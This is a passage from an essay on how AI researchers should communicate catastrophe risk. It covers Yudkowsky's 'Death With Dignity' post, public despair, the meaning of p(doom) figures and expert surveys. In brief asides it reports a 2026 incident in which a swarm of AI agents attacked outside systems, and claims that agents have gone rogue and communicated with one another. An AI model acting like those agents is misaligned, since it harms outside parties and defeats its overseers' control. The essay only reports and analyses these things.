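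Experts also don't agree on a diagnosis for AI. An oncologist has a tissue sample and the records of many earlier patients, while a forecaster has no earlier superintelligence to examine. Even when doctors can't say how long a patient will live, they usually agree that she is ill, whereas Yann LeCun doesn't think AI threatens human survival. An employee of Soares's institute told Barak that trusting the experts no longer works, because others as distinguished as Barak predict very different things. Leaving out the cousin's remark that some experts think he is badly wrong would therefore mislead her.

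The right not to know is weaker for AI forecasts than for a Huntington's test, because taking the test cannot change the gene, while the public may be able to change what happens with AI. Anyone may refuse to discuss extinction at dinner, and friends should respect that. But if nearly every voter avoided the subject, legislators would hear only from AI companies. The former hospice worker recalled that the calmest patients were usually those who had accepted the inevitable. Barak rejects the hospice comparison because he thinks a good outcome is the most likely one. Even someone much more pessimistic should reject it if political action could still prevent the disaster, because accepting the disaster as inevitable would then be a mistake.

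Finally, an oncologist did not cause the patient's tumour, whereas someone who works at an AI company may be helping to create the danger he describes. The same employee told Barak that such comfort would be welcome from an older friend, but not from someone earning millions from what could be humanity's biggest mistake. Barak thanked the employee and said he now understood the point better. He told another critic that people who work on alignment are trying to keep everyone safe, and in his original post he told readers to hold companies, including his own, to account. A closer medical parallel is a surgeon who has injured a patient by mistake. Good practice requires the surgeon to admit the error, explain what the hospital will do about it and let another doctor take over if the patient prefers. The cousin did say that his own company had no plan. If the woman asks why he still works there,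 he owes her an honest answer to that too, and she may reasonably want to hear about the danger from someone who doesn't work there.

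## Researchers who voice despair in public

On their walk, the AI researcher told his cousin that the danger frightened him too, then offered to help her write to her representative. A researcher with less hope might have told her that it was too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, has come close to telling the public that, and some people who share his fears wish he hadn't. Whether he should have depends on what he meant, because three different statements can all sound like despair:

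- "The odds are bad" is a claim about the world. The speaker owes listeners reasons for it and has to revise it if the evidence changes.
- "I have lost hope" is a report about the speaker. It can be perfectly sincere without giving anyone else a reason to feel the same. But most listeners will infer that the odds are close to zero, so a speaker who doesn't think that should say so.
- "There is no point in trying" is a claim about what action can achieve. It needs evidence that nothing anyone does could improve the odds, which is much harder to find than evidence that they are bad. It also commits the speaker to stop trying.

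A researcher can be deeply pessimistic about AI and still keep warning the public. In 2014, before he took charge of MIRI, Nate Soares reportedly saw only a 5 per cent chance that people would build adequate safeguards into advanced AI. He does not save for retirement, yet in March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy introduced him as someone who had kept warning people after the public moved on.

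### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a forum post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. Since survival was out of reach, he argued, people should help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

Yudkowsky defined dignity in a way that required people to keep working, even though this sounds like advice to give up. He measured it by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds earns one unit, however low they start. Suppose the chance of survival is one in a thousand, or odds of 1 to 999. A project that doubles the odds raises the chance to only about two in a thousand, but ten such doublings would bring the odds to 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even. The first doubling adds 0.1 percentage points and the last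 adds nearly 17, but the last depends on the nine before it. The scale is therefore a fair measure of early work that others build on. It overvalues a doubling that nobody follows up, although adding 0.1 percentage points would still save 8 million lives on average in a world of 8 billion. Yudkowsky told readers not to expect enough doublings to save them.

Much of the post is a dialogue with an imagined reader, who asks whether dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle. Yudkowsky answers, "Don't be ridiculous". He also rejects wailing in the streets, staking everything on an unlikely scheme because all is lost otherwise, and lying to keep people's spirits up. He argues that if an unexpected chance of survival appeared, people would have to act together, and they would not believe anyone who had deceived them. So he made the first two statements and rejected the third.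 He admitted, though, that he had burned himself out when the odds of survival looked closer to even, and was now trying a little less hard.

The April Fools' Day date made all this harder to interpret. At the end, the imagined reader asks whether it is a joke, and Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!" He then says that readers must decide what to believe by working out what is true. A colleague at MIRI later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and this last answer were jokes. MIRI had no policy of despair, and its researchers disagreed about the odds. In a survey the year before, five of them had put the chance of a bad outcome at between 66 and 98 per cent.

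Yudkowsky meant the joke as an easy way out for readers who would take the truth badly, but it breaks his own rule against lying to keep people calm. A doctor who gave a grim prognosis and then said she was joking would leave her patient unsure what she believed, without sparing him anything. One commenter took a long time to decide whether the post expressed Yudkowsky's real views, and another, writing months later, was "pretty sure" that it was a joke.

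### How readers took the post

The post drew more than 500 comments. One reader wrote that it had brought them to tears and asked for mental health guidance. Another wrote that, whatever the odds, aiming for a dignified death was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". But the post had the opposite effect on some people. One reader realised that the experts had no solution, decided to work on alignment, and set aside four days to see whether they could make progress. Another compared giving up the pretence of success to noticing one's feet on the ground. Defenders of the mindset argued that soldiers in a hopeless battle can resolve to fight to their last breath without believing in a miracle. These people all chose to comment on a forum about AI risk, so their reactions cannot show whether the post discouraged more readers than it steadied.

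A few readers concluded that desperate measures were worth considering, which Yudkowsky had explicitly rejected. One wanted to reconsider plans that people had discarded as too risky, because "a cornered rat should always fight". Another could imagine a world war being a great thing if both sides destroyed each other's data centres. Despair can make people reckless as well as passive, because those who expect everyone to die may think they have nothing to lose.

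In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but objected to its name. When he searched online for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives, so the phrase suggests accepting death instead of resisting it. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game, and plays to be ready if one turns up. The player stays aware of the poor odds but has something to aim for. Critics replied that card players know what is in the deck, whereas nobody knows what could save humanity from AI, so people might bet on outs that don't exist and ruin real ones they hadn't noticed. Ladish agreed that people might have to spend most of their time looking for outs, and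 he wasn't sure that his phrase would suit everyone.

Later that year a forum member called Valentine went further in a post titled "Here's the exit". He argued that many people on the forum were addicted to thinking about AI because it distracted them from some older pain. The body's emergency reactions suit dangers that need action within minutes, he wrote, so anyone who feels them about AI is "hallucinating". He accepted that the risk was real, but advised people to "get sober" before trying to reduce it. A later edition of *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), a collection of advice prompted by Yudkowsky's post, added Valentine's post as an escape for people who really need one.

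Some readers recognised themselves in what Valentine wrote, and one wished they had read it during a bad period in 2018. Others answered that they were afraid because they wanted the people they loved to live. Valentine was probably right about himself and some others, but he presented his own experience as everyone's. Fear of a danger that is years away isn't a delusion just because panic may be useless against it.

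### A child's tooth

Yudkowsky (2023) reached a far larger audience with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay published in TIME magazine on 29 March 2023. He argued that the six-month pause proposed in that month's open letter was much too little. The essay quoted an email from his partner, whose young daughter had just lost a tooth. Seeing this on the same day as GPT-4's standardised test results had overwhelmed her, and she worried that telling him would add to his grief. Yudkowsky wrote that when insiders are grieving over a daughter's first lost tooth because they think she won't grow up, the time for political manoeuvring over a six-month pause has passed.

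The essay is full of grief, but he did not tell readers to give up. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on rogue data centres, and wrote that this would give the girl a chance to live. He had also felt "a tiny flash of hope" when he learned that people outside the industry often respond to the danger by suggesting that nobody build such AI.

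In a forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader reported breaking down in tears and agreed that everything should shut down. Another participant sent the essay to four friends who did not work on AI. One friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but favoured slowing development drastically because experts took the possibility seriously. A second friend also wanted safeguards, but found the essay overwrought and thought its argument had gaps.

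Günther Anders thought people had to work at imagining abstract dangers, and Yudkowsky's passage about the tooth makes this one easier to imagine. But the passage would be just as moving if his argument were wrong. It also concerns a real child, who may one day read that her family did not expect her to grow up. Her mother gave permission to publish the email, but the girl was too young to have a say.

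### What Yudkowsky and MIRI have said since

In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* (2023), a podcast presenter asks Yudkowsky about a remark he attributes to a MIRI executive: "We've given up hope, but not the fight." In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), Yudkowsky tells a general audience that no widely persuasive hope has "stood up to skeptical examination". By "hope" he means a reason to expect survival, not a feeling, so a listener who disagrees can respond by offering such a reason.

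MIRI's pessimism has become more specific. In 2020 Soares admitted that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", according to a later MIRI strategy update. MIRI (2024) reported in its April newsletter that it was increasingly pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, but "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" that governments might agree to halt frontier development. It therefore made public communication and policy its priority. A year later MIRI (2025) still thought that trends were "increasingly pointing to disaster".

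The change of priorities shows that despair can be useful when it is about something specific. A researcher who announces that a line of work has failed may save others from spending years on it and direct them to better work. "I have lost hope of solving alignment in time" is specific enough to do this, unlike "I have lost hope."

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, published in December 2025, Yudkowsky explained why he won't act tormented. Journalists often ask how he is coping with the end of the world, and he usually tells them that he has "a great distaste for drama" and that it isn't about him. He thinks going mad as doom approaches is a cliché and regards sanity as a skill, though he doubts that his own methods will work for others. One reader asked whether he had given up and, if not, what his plan was. At an event in January 2026, he still maintained that everyone will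 die if anyone builds a black-box superintelligence, meaning one whose workings nobody understands (Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026)).

### Whether to say it in public

A researcher who feels hopeless because they expect everyone to die would mislead people by acting cheerful when asked how they feel. Listeners judge what a speaker believes partly by the speaker's manner, so someone who describes the end of the world in an upbeat, promotional tone will seem not to mean it. Grief can reassure listeners that the speaker isn't selling anything, but it is weaker proof of sincerity than Jacob Coxon's resignation, because faking grief is much easier than giving up a job.

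Researchers who speak calmly aren't necessarily hiding despair. Two of the writings that Scammell and DivineMango collected take different views of how a bleak future should make people feel. Yudkowsky's early essay "Feeling Rational" defends sadness as a reasonable response to terrible things. Alex Turner, replying to the 2022 post, accepts for the sake of argument that the future is horrible and asks what theorem requires him to be glum about it. They can both be right, since people with the same estimate may feel differently. Researchers therefore have a duty not to fake their feelings, but they don't have to display them.

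Listeners can't work out the odds of disaster from a speaker's mood. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), a forum member recalls finding Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022, though the danger "didn't feel that real". It began to feel real only after the 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. The incident was new evidence, but it also made an old argument vivid. Yudkowsky's despair in 2022 may also have had more than one cause. He was exhausted, and one sympathetic commenter thought he was writing partly as therapy. He could have been exhausted and still right about the odds, but his exhaustion gave nobody else a reason to lose hope.

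Displays of feeling also give critics something to discuss besides the argument. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, traces Yudkowsky's warnings to a fear of death and quotes Yudkowsky's eulogy for his brother, who died in 2004 aged 19. Watkins concedes that he cannot tell whether AI will kill everyone, so his diagnosis does not refute the forecast. Such criticism gives Yudkowsky good reason to keep telling journalists that the issue isn't about him.

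A leading researcher's despair also carries more weight than a stranger's, because listeners assume that the researcher knows something they don't. Ladish had spoken to a prominent alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant talk of every plan failing, but Ladish was unsure how large the effect was. One second-hand report is thin evidence that despair spreads, though there is some historical support. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) describes how, after physicists in the 1850s concluded that the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable, a sense of inevitable doom spread through intellectual culture and people grieved over an end that none of them would live to see.

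If despair does spread, it can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a treaty will pass only if 1,000 people campaign for it, and each will join only if they expect the others to. The treaty will pass if they all expect success, but if a respected researcher persuades them that it is hopeless, it will fail and the researcher will seem to have been right. An equally grim estimate does less damage if the speaker also says what could improve the odds.

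Growing despair is also hard to interpret. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) repeats a friend's comparison of AI doom talk to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever. If a researcher sounds more desperate every year, listeners can't tell whether the evidence has worsened or only the researcher's mood, unless the researcher said beforehand what signs to look for.

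A leading researcher may say publicly that they have lost hope, provided they present this as their own feeling and give the odds and reasons separately. Nobody yet knows enough to tell the public that there is no point in trying. They would have to rule out every treaty and discovery that might help, as well as any mistake in their own reasoning. Even Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2022 that he might be wrong in a way that made survival easier.

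The setting matters too. Hundreds of people argued with the 2022 post in replies that other readers could see, but most people who read TIME had only the essay. A researcher writing for readers like them could say, "I think we will probably lose, and it grieves me. Some colleagues who have seen the same evidence are more hopeful. I'm working for a treaty because I think it could change the odds." A researcher who could not honestly write the last sentence can still publish an estimate and the reasons for it, but should probably share the despair only with a trusted friend, as Yudkowsky advised anyone who needed to break down.

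## Stating a personal probability of catastrophe

Researchers who state the odds of catastrophe separately from their grief still have to choose how to express those odds. Many give a percentage, which people who work on AI call their p(doom). Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent. In the autumn of 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, publicly called this "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

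### What kind of number it is

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how confident one person is that a catastrophe will happen. Someone with a p(doom) of 10 per cent is as confident of catastrophe as of drawing the only red ball from a bag that also holds nine white ones. Another person with the same information can honestly give a different number, but each person's estimates must be consistent with one another. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10 per cent cannot consistently put the chance by 2046 at 5 per cent, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

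People can check a weather forecaster's subjective probabilities by counting how often it rained on the days when she said 30 per cent. They can't check extinction forecasts this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to check the forecast. Survival is only weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one researcher gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 1 per cent. If humanity survives the decade, the result favours the second researcher by a factor of only 1.1, because the first gave survival a 90 per cent chance and the second gave it 99.

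Counting the people AI has killed so far would not help estimate the probability of catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that this would probably produce a very low figure, but for today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

Hinton's record on other questions also does not show how good he is at estimating the chance of extinction. In 2016 he suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists, which was badly wrong. He told the Guardian that people once thought it far-fetched that AI agents would go rogue and communicate with one another, and that this has since happened.

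### Different events, periods and conditions

People who give these figures are often answering different questions. The table draws on Constantin's report, on Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and on *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Paul Christiano later became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Victoria Krakovna is a researcher at Google DeepMind.

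| Speaker | Figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2026 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | The coming decades | None given |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | "most humans die" | "within 10 years of building powerful AI" | Someone builds AI that makes human labour obsolete |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" | The same | The same |
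| Krakovna, 2023 | "like 20 percent or something" | Krakovna herself dies from AI | Before 2100 | None given |

Christiano gave both figures at the same time, yet one is more than twice the other. If the deaths of most people count as messing up the future, the other 26 points cover futures in which most people survive those ten years but humanity has lost something it cannot get back. Anyone who heard only "a 46 per cent chance of doom" would probably think Christiano meant that everyone would die. Both figures also assume that someone builds the AI, so a listener who thinks that is only 50 per cent likely would have to halve them.

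Leaving out the time period matters just as much. If the risk stays constant, a 10 per cent chance over 30 years is about 0.35 per cent a year, while the same chance over ten years is about 1.05 per cent a year. According to *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Hinton told the BBC in September that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away and now thinks it may be ten years or less. Someone whose timeline shortens like this can keep saying "10 per cent" while becoming much more pessimistic.

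Speakers also tend to leave out what they expect people to do about the danger. A page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website calls a single p(doom) "defeatist" for this reason. One person may give a high figure because they think nobody can prevent the catastrophe, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. If most experts mean the second and the public hears the first, people may give up trying to prevent a disaster they could have stopped. The page recommends giving several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society.

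### Why give a number at all

Words are even vaguer. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

AI forecasts made in words can leave the size of the risk unclear. In September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. "Meaningful risk" could mean 2 per cent or 40 per cent. A reader of a blog post by the research group AI Impacts complained that they could not tell whether its arguments were meant to show a risk under 20 per cent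 or over 50 per cent. The reader thought the difference "hugely important", because the lower risk would be worth working hard on, while the higher one would call for drastic measures soon.

People can also challenge a number. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80 per cent and had been about 20 per cent two years earlier. Listeners can ask what he learned in between. If he had called the danger "serious" both times, they would not have known that his estimate had changed.

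How exact the number needs to be depends on what someone will do with it. A researcher quoted on Marcus's blog argues that a p(doom) matters only when someone faces a particular choice. Hardly anyone would board Hinton's bus at a 5 per cent risk either, so that choice doesn't require an exact number. But people lose little by refusing a bus ride, while halting AI could deprive them of the cures they hope for. Someone who would accept a 1 per cent risk for those cures, but not a 10 per cent risk, needs to know which it is.

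### Too unreliable to use?

Huang objected that a claim is not science just because a scientist makes it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the same objection much more carefully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that car insurers estimate risk from past accidents, and that astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. They call probabilities of AI extinction "feelings dressed up as numbers" because forecasters have neither comparable cases nor a reliable theory.

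They also doubt that a good record on other questions would help. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a probability below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. If that minimum were 10 per cent, the same formula would give about ten thousand, because larger errors are easier to detect. A busy forecaster might make that many forecasts in a career, though not on questions that resemble extinction.

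This matters, in their view, because governments should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who cite a probability must be able to explain where it came from.

The podcast Doom Debates accused Narayanan and Kapoor of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology" in its episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024). On the Bayesian view, probabilities are degrees of belief that people revise as evidence comes in, so people can assign a probability to an event that has no past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object that these particular estimates have too little basis.

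A reader of the essay had a better reply, which was that the uncertainty also applies to arguments against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but that is also a judgement about an unprecedented event, with no track record to support it. Without a way to estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a policy would increase it. They answer that the burden falls on those who want to restrict freedom. People who never agreed to run the risk might put that burden on the companies instead.

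Another reader raised a harder problem, which is that AI has no baseline to measure safety work against. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and that figure shows how much deflection is worth. There is no equivalent figure for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product. The reader concluded that the whole approach was useless, but that goes too far. A speaker can still compare two courses of action, such as continuing at the present pace and an enforced halt, without knowing what would happen if nobody did any safety work.

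Narayanan and Kapoor want each forecast to come with an account of its method and evidence, but they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. So their argument is a good reason not to base a law on a bare percentage, but it doesn't excuse a researcher from answering a friend who asks how worried they are.

### False precision and lost conditions

A figure such as 46 per cent looks like a measurement, so some researchers give a range instead. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Jan Leike of Anthropic agreed in 2023 with an interviewer's guess of more than 10 and less than 90 per cent. These answers are more candid than a single figure, but they don't explain why the speaker is so unsure.

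*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses a six-sided die to show how a single probability can hide uncertainty. Suppose someone has seen three of the sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, depending on how many of the unseen sides have stars. If asked for a single probability, the person might say 1/3, because one of the three sides they have seen has a star, but that number doesn't show that they haven't seen the other three.

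Two experts who both say "25 per cent" may mean very different things. Lohn splits each view into certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to one. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who knows everything relevant might assign 0.25, 0.75 and 0. One who knows almost nothing might assign 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which also comes to 25 per cent. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe.

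Those two questions would also suit a public audience, but the numbers would not. The second expert regards catastrophe as 99.7 per cent "plausible" in Lohn's technical sense, and a headline that quoted the figure without explaining that sense could do a lot of damage. Lohn admits that his method is still an attempt "to quantify the unknowable".

Even a carefully stated probability can lose its meaning when others repeat it. Axios gives Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent without saying what time period it covers. The South Korean outlet NewsTomato's *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에 “AI종말론 그만하라…무책임”* (2026) first describes his 10 per cent as the chance that society will collapse, then a few paragraphs later gives 10 to 20 per cent as the chance of extinction. The Chinese report on his BBC interview attributes Evan Hubinger's estimate to Jacob Coxon. People also disagree about which probabilities are optimistic.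 Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, thought her p(doom) of 15 per cent made her an optimist, while Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that word for a figure about a thousand times lower.

### Hinton's two figures

Hinton's own estimate is higher than the one he usually gives. *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*, a list of references, cites a 2024 video clip on X in which he says he thinks the existential risk is more than 50 per cent, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He considers 10 to 20 per cent plausible after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knows. He adds that people have a good chance of surviving.

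The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book quotes only his figure above 50 per cent, and most news reports give only his lower one.

Adjusting an estimate to account for colleagues' views can be reasonable, because disagreement from well-informed people who have seen the same evidence is some reason to think you have made a mistake. Hinton may have reached 50 per cent by his own reasoning, then come to believe 10 to 20 per cent after allowing for the chance that he is wrong. If so, giving the lower figure is modest and honest. But if he still believes the higher figure and gives the lower one because it sounds more respectable, he is misleading people. His words fit either reading. One way to tell would be to ask which figure he uses in his own decisions.

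Hinton's adjustment also depends on the method used to combine estimates, and he has not explained how he reached 10 to 20 per cent. If he combined his 50 per cent with a colleague's 1 per cent, a simple average would give about 26 per cent. Logarithmic pooling, a standard method that Lohn describes for experts who have seen the same evidence, would give about 9 per cent.

If every expert adopted the group's average estimate, the public would learn less. Say that five of ten researchers, reasoning on their own, would put the probability of catastrophe at 50 per cent, and the other five at 2 per cent. If each adopts the average, all ten will say 26 per cent. The public will hear agreement on a figure that no researcher reached independently, and will not know that the experts are deeply divided.

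Hinton has not hidden his view, since he gave on camera both his own estimate and the lower figure he usually quotes. But someone who hears only "10 to 20 per cent" will probably assume that it is his own estimate. He could prevent this by adding, "On my own I'd say more than half, but people I respect think it's much less, so I usually say 10 to 20."

### Ten per cent within a decade

A forecast of "10 per cent within ten years" comes to about 1 per cent a year if the risk is the same every year. In recent official life tables for the United States, a 20-year-old's chance of dying within the year is roughly 0.1 per cent, higher for men and lower for women. The forecast would therefore add about ten times the risk that a 20-year-old already faces from everything else. An American's yearly risk of dying reaches about 1 per cent at around the age of 60.

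This also means there is a 90 per cent chance that the catastrophe doesn't happen in those ten years. A speaker who mentions only the tenfold comparison, or only the 90 per cent, is choosing how frightened the listener will be.

The comparison is limited because the life table comes from counting deaths, whereas the forecast is one person's judgement. Also, few forecasters think the risk is the same every year, since it depends on when somebody builds a dangerous system. If the risk were 0.2 per cent a year for the first five years, it would have to be about 1.9 per cent a year for the next five to reach the same total.

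The two risks also fall on people differently. Of a hundred 20-year-olds, ordinary causes will probably kill about one by the age of 30. A 10 per cent forecast of extinction from AI means a one-in-ten chance that such a catastrophe kills all of them and a nine-in-ten chance that it kills none, not that AI will kill ten of them.

### What to say along with the number

A responsible statement gives the event, the period, the condition, the basis for the estimate and what would change it. With invented figures, a researcher might say:

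"I think there's about a one-in-ten chance that AI kills nearly everyone by 2036 if companies carry on at this pace, and perhaps one in fifty if governments enforce a halt. That's my judgement, and nobody can calculate it. I base it on how often today's systems do things their makers tried to prevent, and on our lack of a proven way to control much more capable ones. I'd lower the estimate if somebody found a control method that outside testers couldn't break, and raise it if systems kept escaping despite better safeguards."

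A speaker who gives a probability of catastrophe should use the same sentence to say what event it refers to, what period it covers and what condition it assumes, because an editor who cuts the clip will probably keep that sentence whole. A speaker without time for this could leave out the number and say that the danger is serious and that nobody knows the odds.

Speakers most often leave out what would change their minds, though saying so would partly make up for their lack of a track record. Within a year or two, people could check whether the researcher's estimate had moved as the researcher said it would. If a researcher can't think of anything that would lower the figure, listeners have little reason to treat it as an estimate.

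## Reporting disagreement and uncertainty honestly

Researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ so much that journalists, teachers and campaigners often prefer to report what "experts" think. How honest this is depends on whom they ask and how they summarize the answers.

### Three headlines from ten answers

Suppose ten AI experts estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad by 2100. They answer 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90 per cent. Three newspapers receive the list and print three headlines:

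- "Typical AI expert sees 5 per cent chance of catastrophe." This is the median, the middle of the answers in order of size.
- "AI experts put risk of catastrophe at 19 per cent on average." This is the mean. The answers add up to 189, and a tenth of that is 18.9.
- "Four in ten AI experts see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe."

All three are true, but someone who reads only the first will think experts are mildly worried. The second suggests that experts broadly agree the danger is very large, and the third suggests that they have split into two camps.

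The mean of 18.9 per cent describes these ten experts badly, since seven of them gave a lower figure, and it would fall to 11 per cent without the one who said 90. It is still useful as the estimate someone would reach if they thought each expert equally likely to be right. The median of 5 per cent is steadier, but it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried experts are. It would stay at 5 even if the four highest answers all rose to 99 per cent.

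An honest report needs only a few more words: "We asked ten AI researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad by 2100. Six said 5 per cent or less, two said 10 or 20, and two said 50 or more. These are personal judgements, and nobody can calculate the true figure." The newspaper should also explain how it chose the ten and how many others declined to answer.

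### What AI researchers have told surveys

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the 1,321 people who answered that question. IFLScience reported the 5 per cent as the mean, though the actual mean was more than three times as high. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

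Small changes in wording produced odd results. Another random group estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10 per cent, although losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause it.

The more common complaint is that only 15 per cent of those invited took part. A reader who commented on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that unconcerned researchers didn't bother to open the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because of how it framed its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If half of the respondents gave a figure of 5 per cent or more, they make up only 7 or 8 per cent of the people invited, and there is no data on the views of those who didn't respond.

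AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers part of the concern about who responded to its survey well. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5 per cent among people who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners did not produce the figure. AI Impacts concedes that the estimates are rough and that many respondents may not have meant literal extinction, so the statement "Researchers see a 5 per cent chance of extinction" claims too much.

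A larger survey appears to contradict this one. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what one thing most worried them about AI, and 3 per cent named existential risk. Intelligibberish reported the result under the title *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), and the team's own account, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that they seem not to be. But the question asked only for their greatest worry, so a researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still have named misinformation, because it is already happening. The response rate was also only 4 per cent, according to AI Impacts.

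The team made a fair complaint that the range of views among researchers is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (reported in Tech Brew, 2025).

The most recent survey, from November 2026, asked researchers about policy, and more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This does not mean that more than half expect a catastrophe, since a researcher might consider even a 2 per cent chance far too high, or put the chance at zero and want a slower pace to protect jobs.

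### Specialists and trained forecasters

People who build AI may not be especially good at forecasting. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were specialists in AI or another danger, and others were "superforecasters", who have excellent records on short-term questions about world events. They made forecasts alone and then argued in teams, with rewards for accuracy and persuasiveness. By the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion had barely narrowed the gap.

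The superforecasters tended to start from how rarely anything like extinction happens, and they doubted that an AI could or would kill everyone. The specialists gave more weight to arguments about how a new kind of mind might behave. The superforecasters could also discount the specialists' views because people who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. The specialists could discount the superforecasters' good records because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, those records may not carry over to extinction.

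In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. Over the next thousand years, however, the sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as extinction or a major fall in population, and the concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance. Much of the disagreement was about timing. A newspaper that reported only the sceptics' 0.12 per cent would make them seem far less worried about AI than they are.

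Accuracy so far does not show whether to believe superforecasters or specialists. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 per cent.

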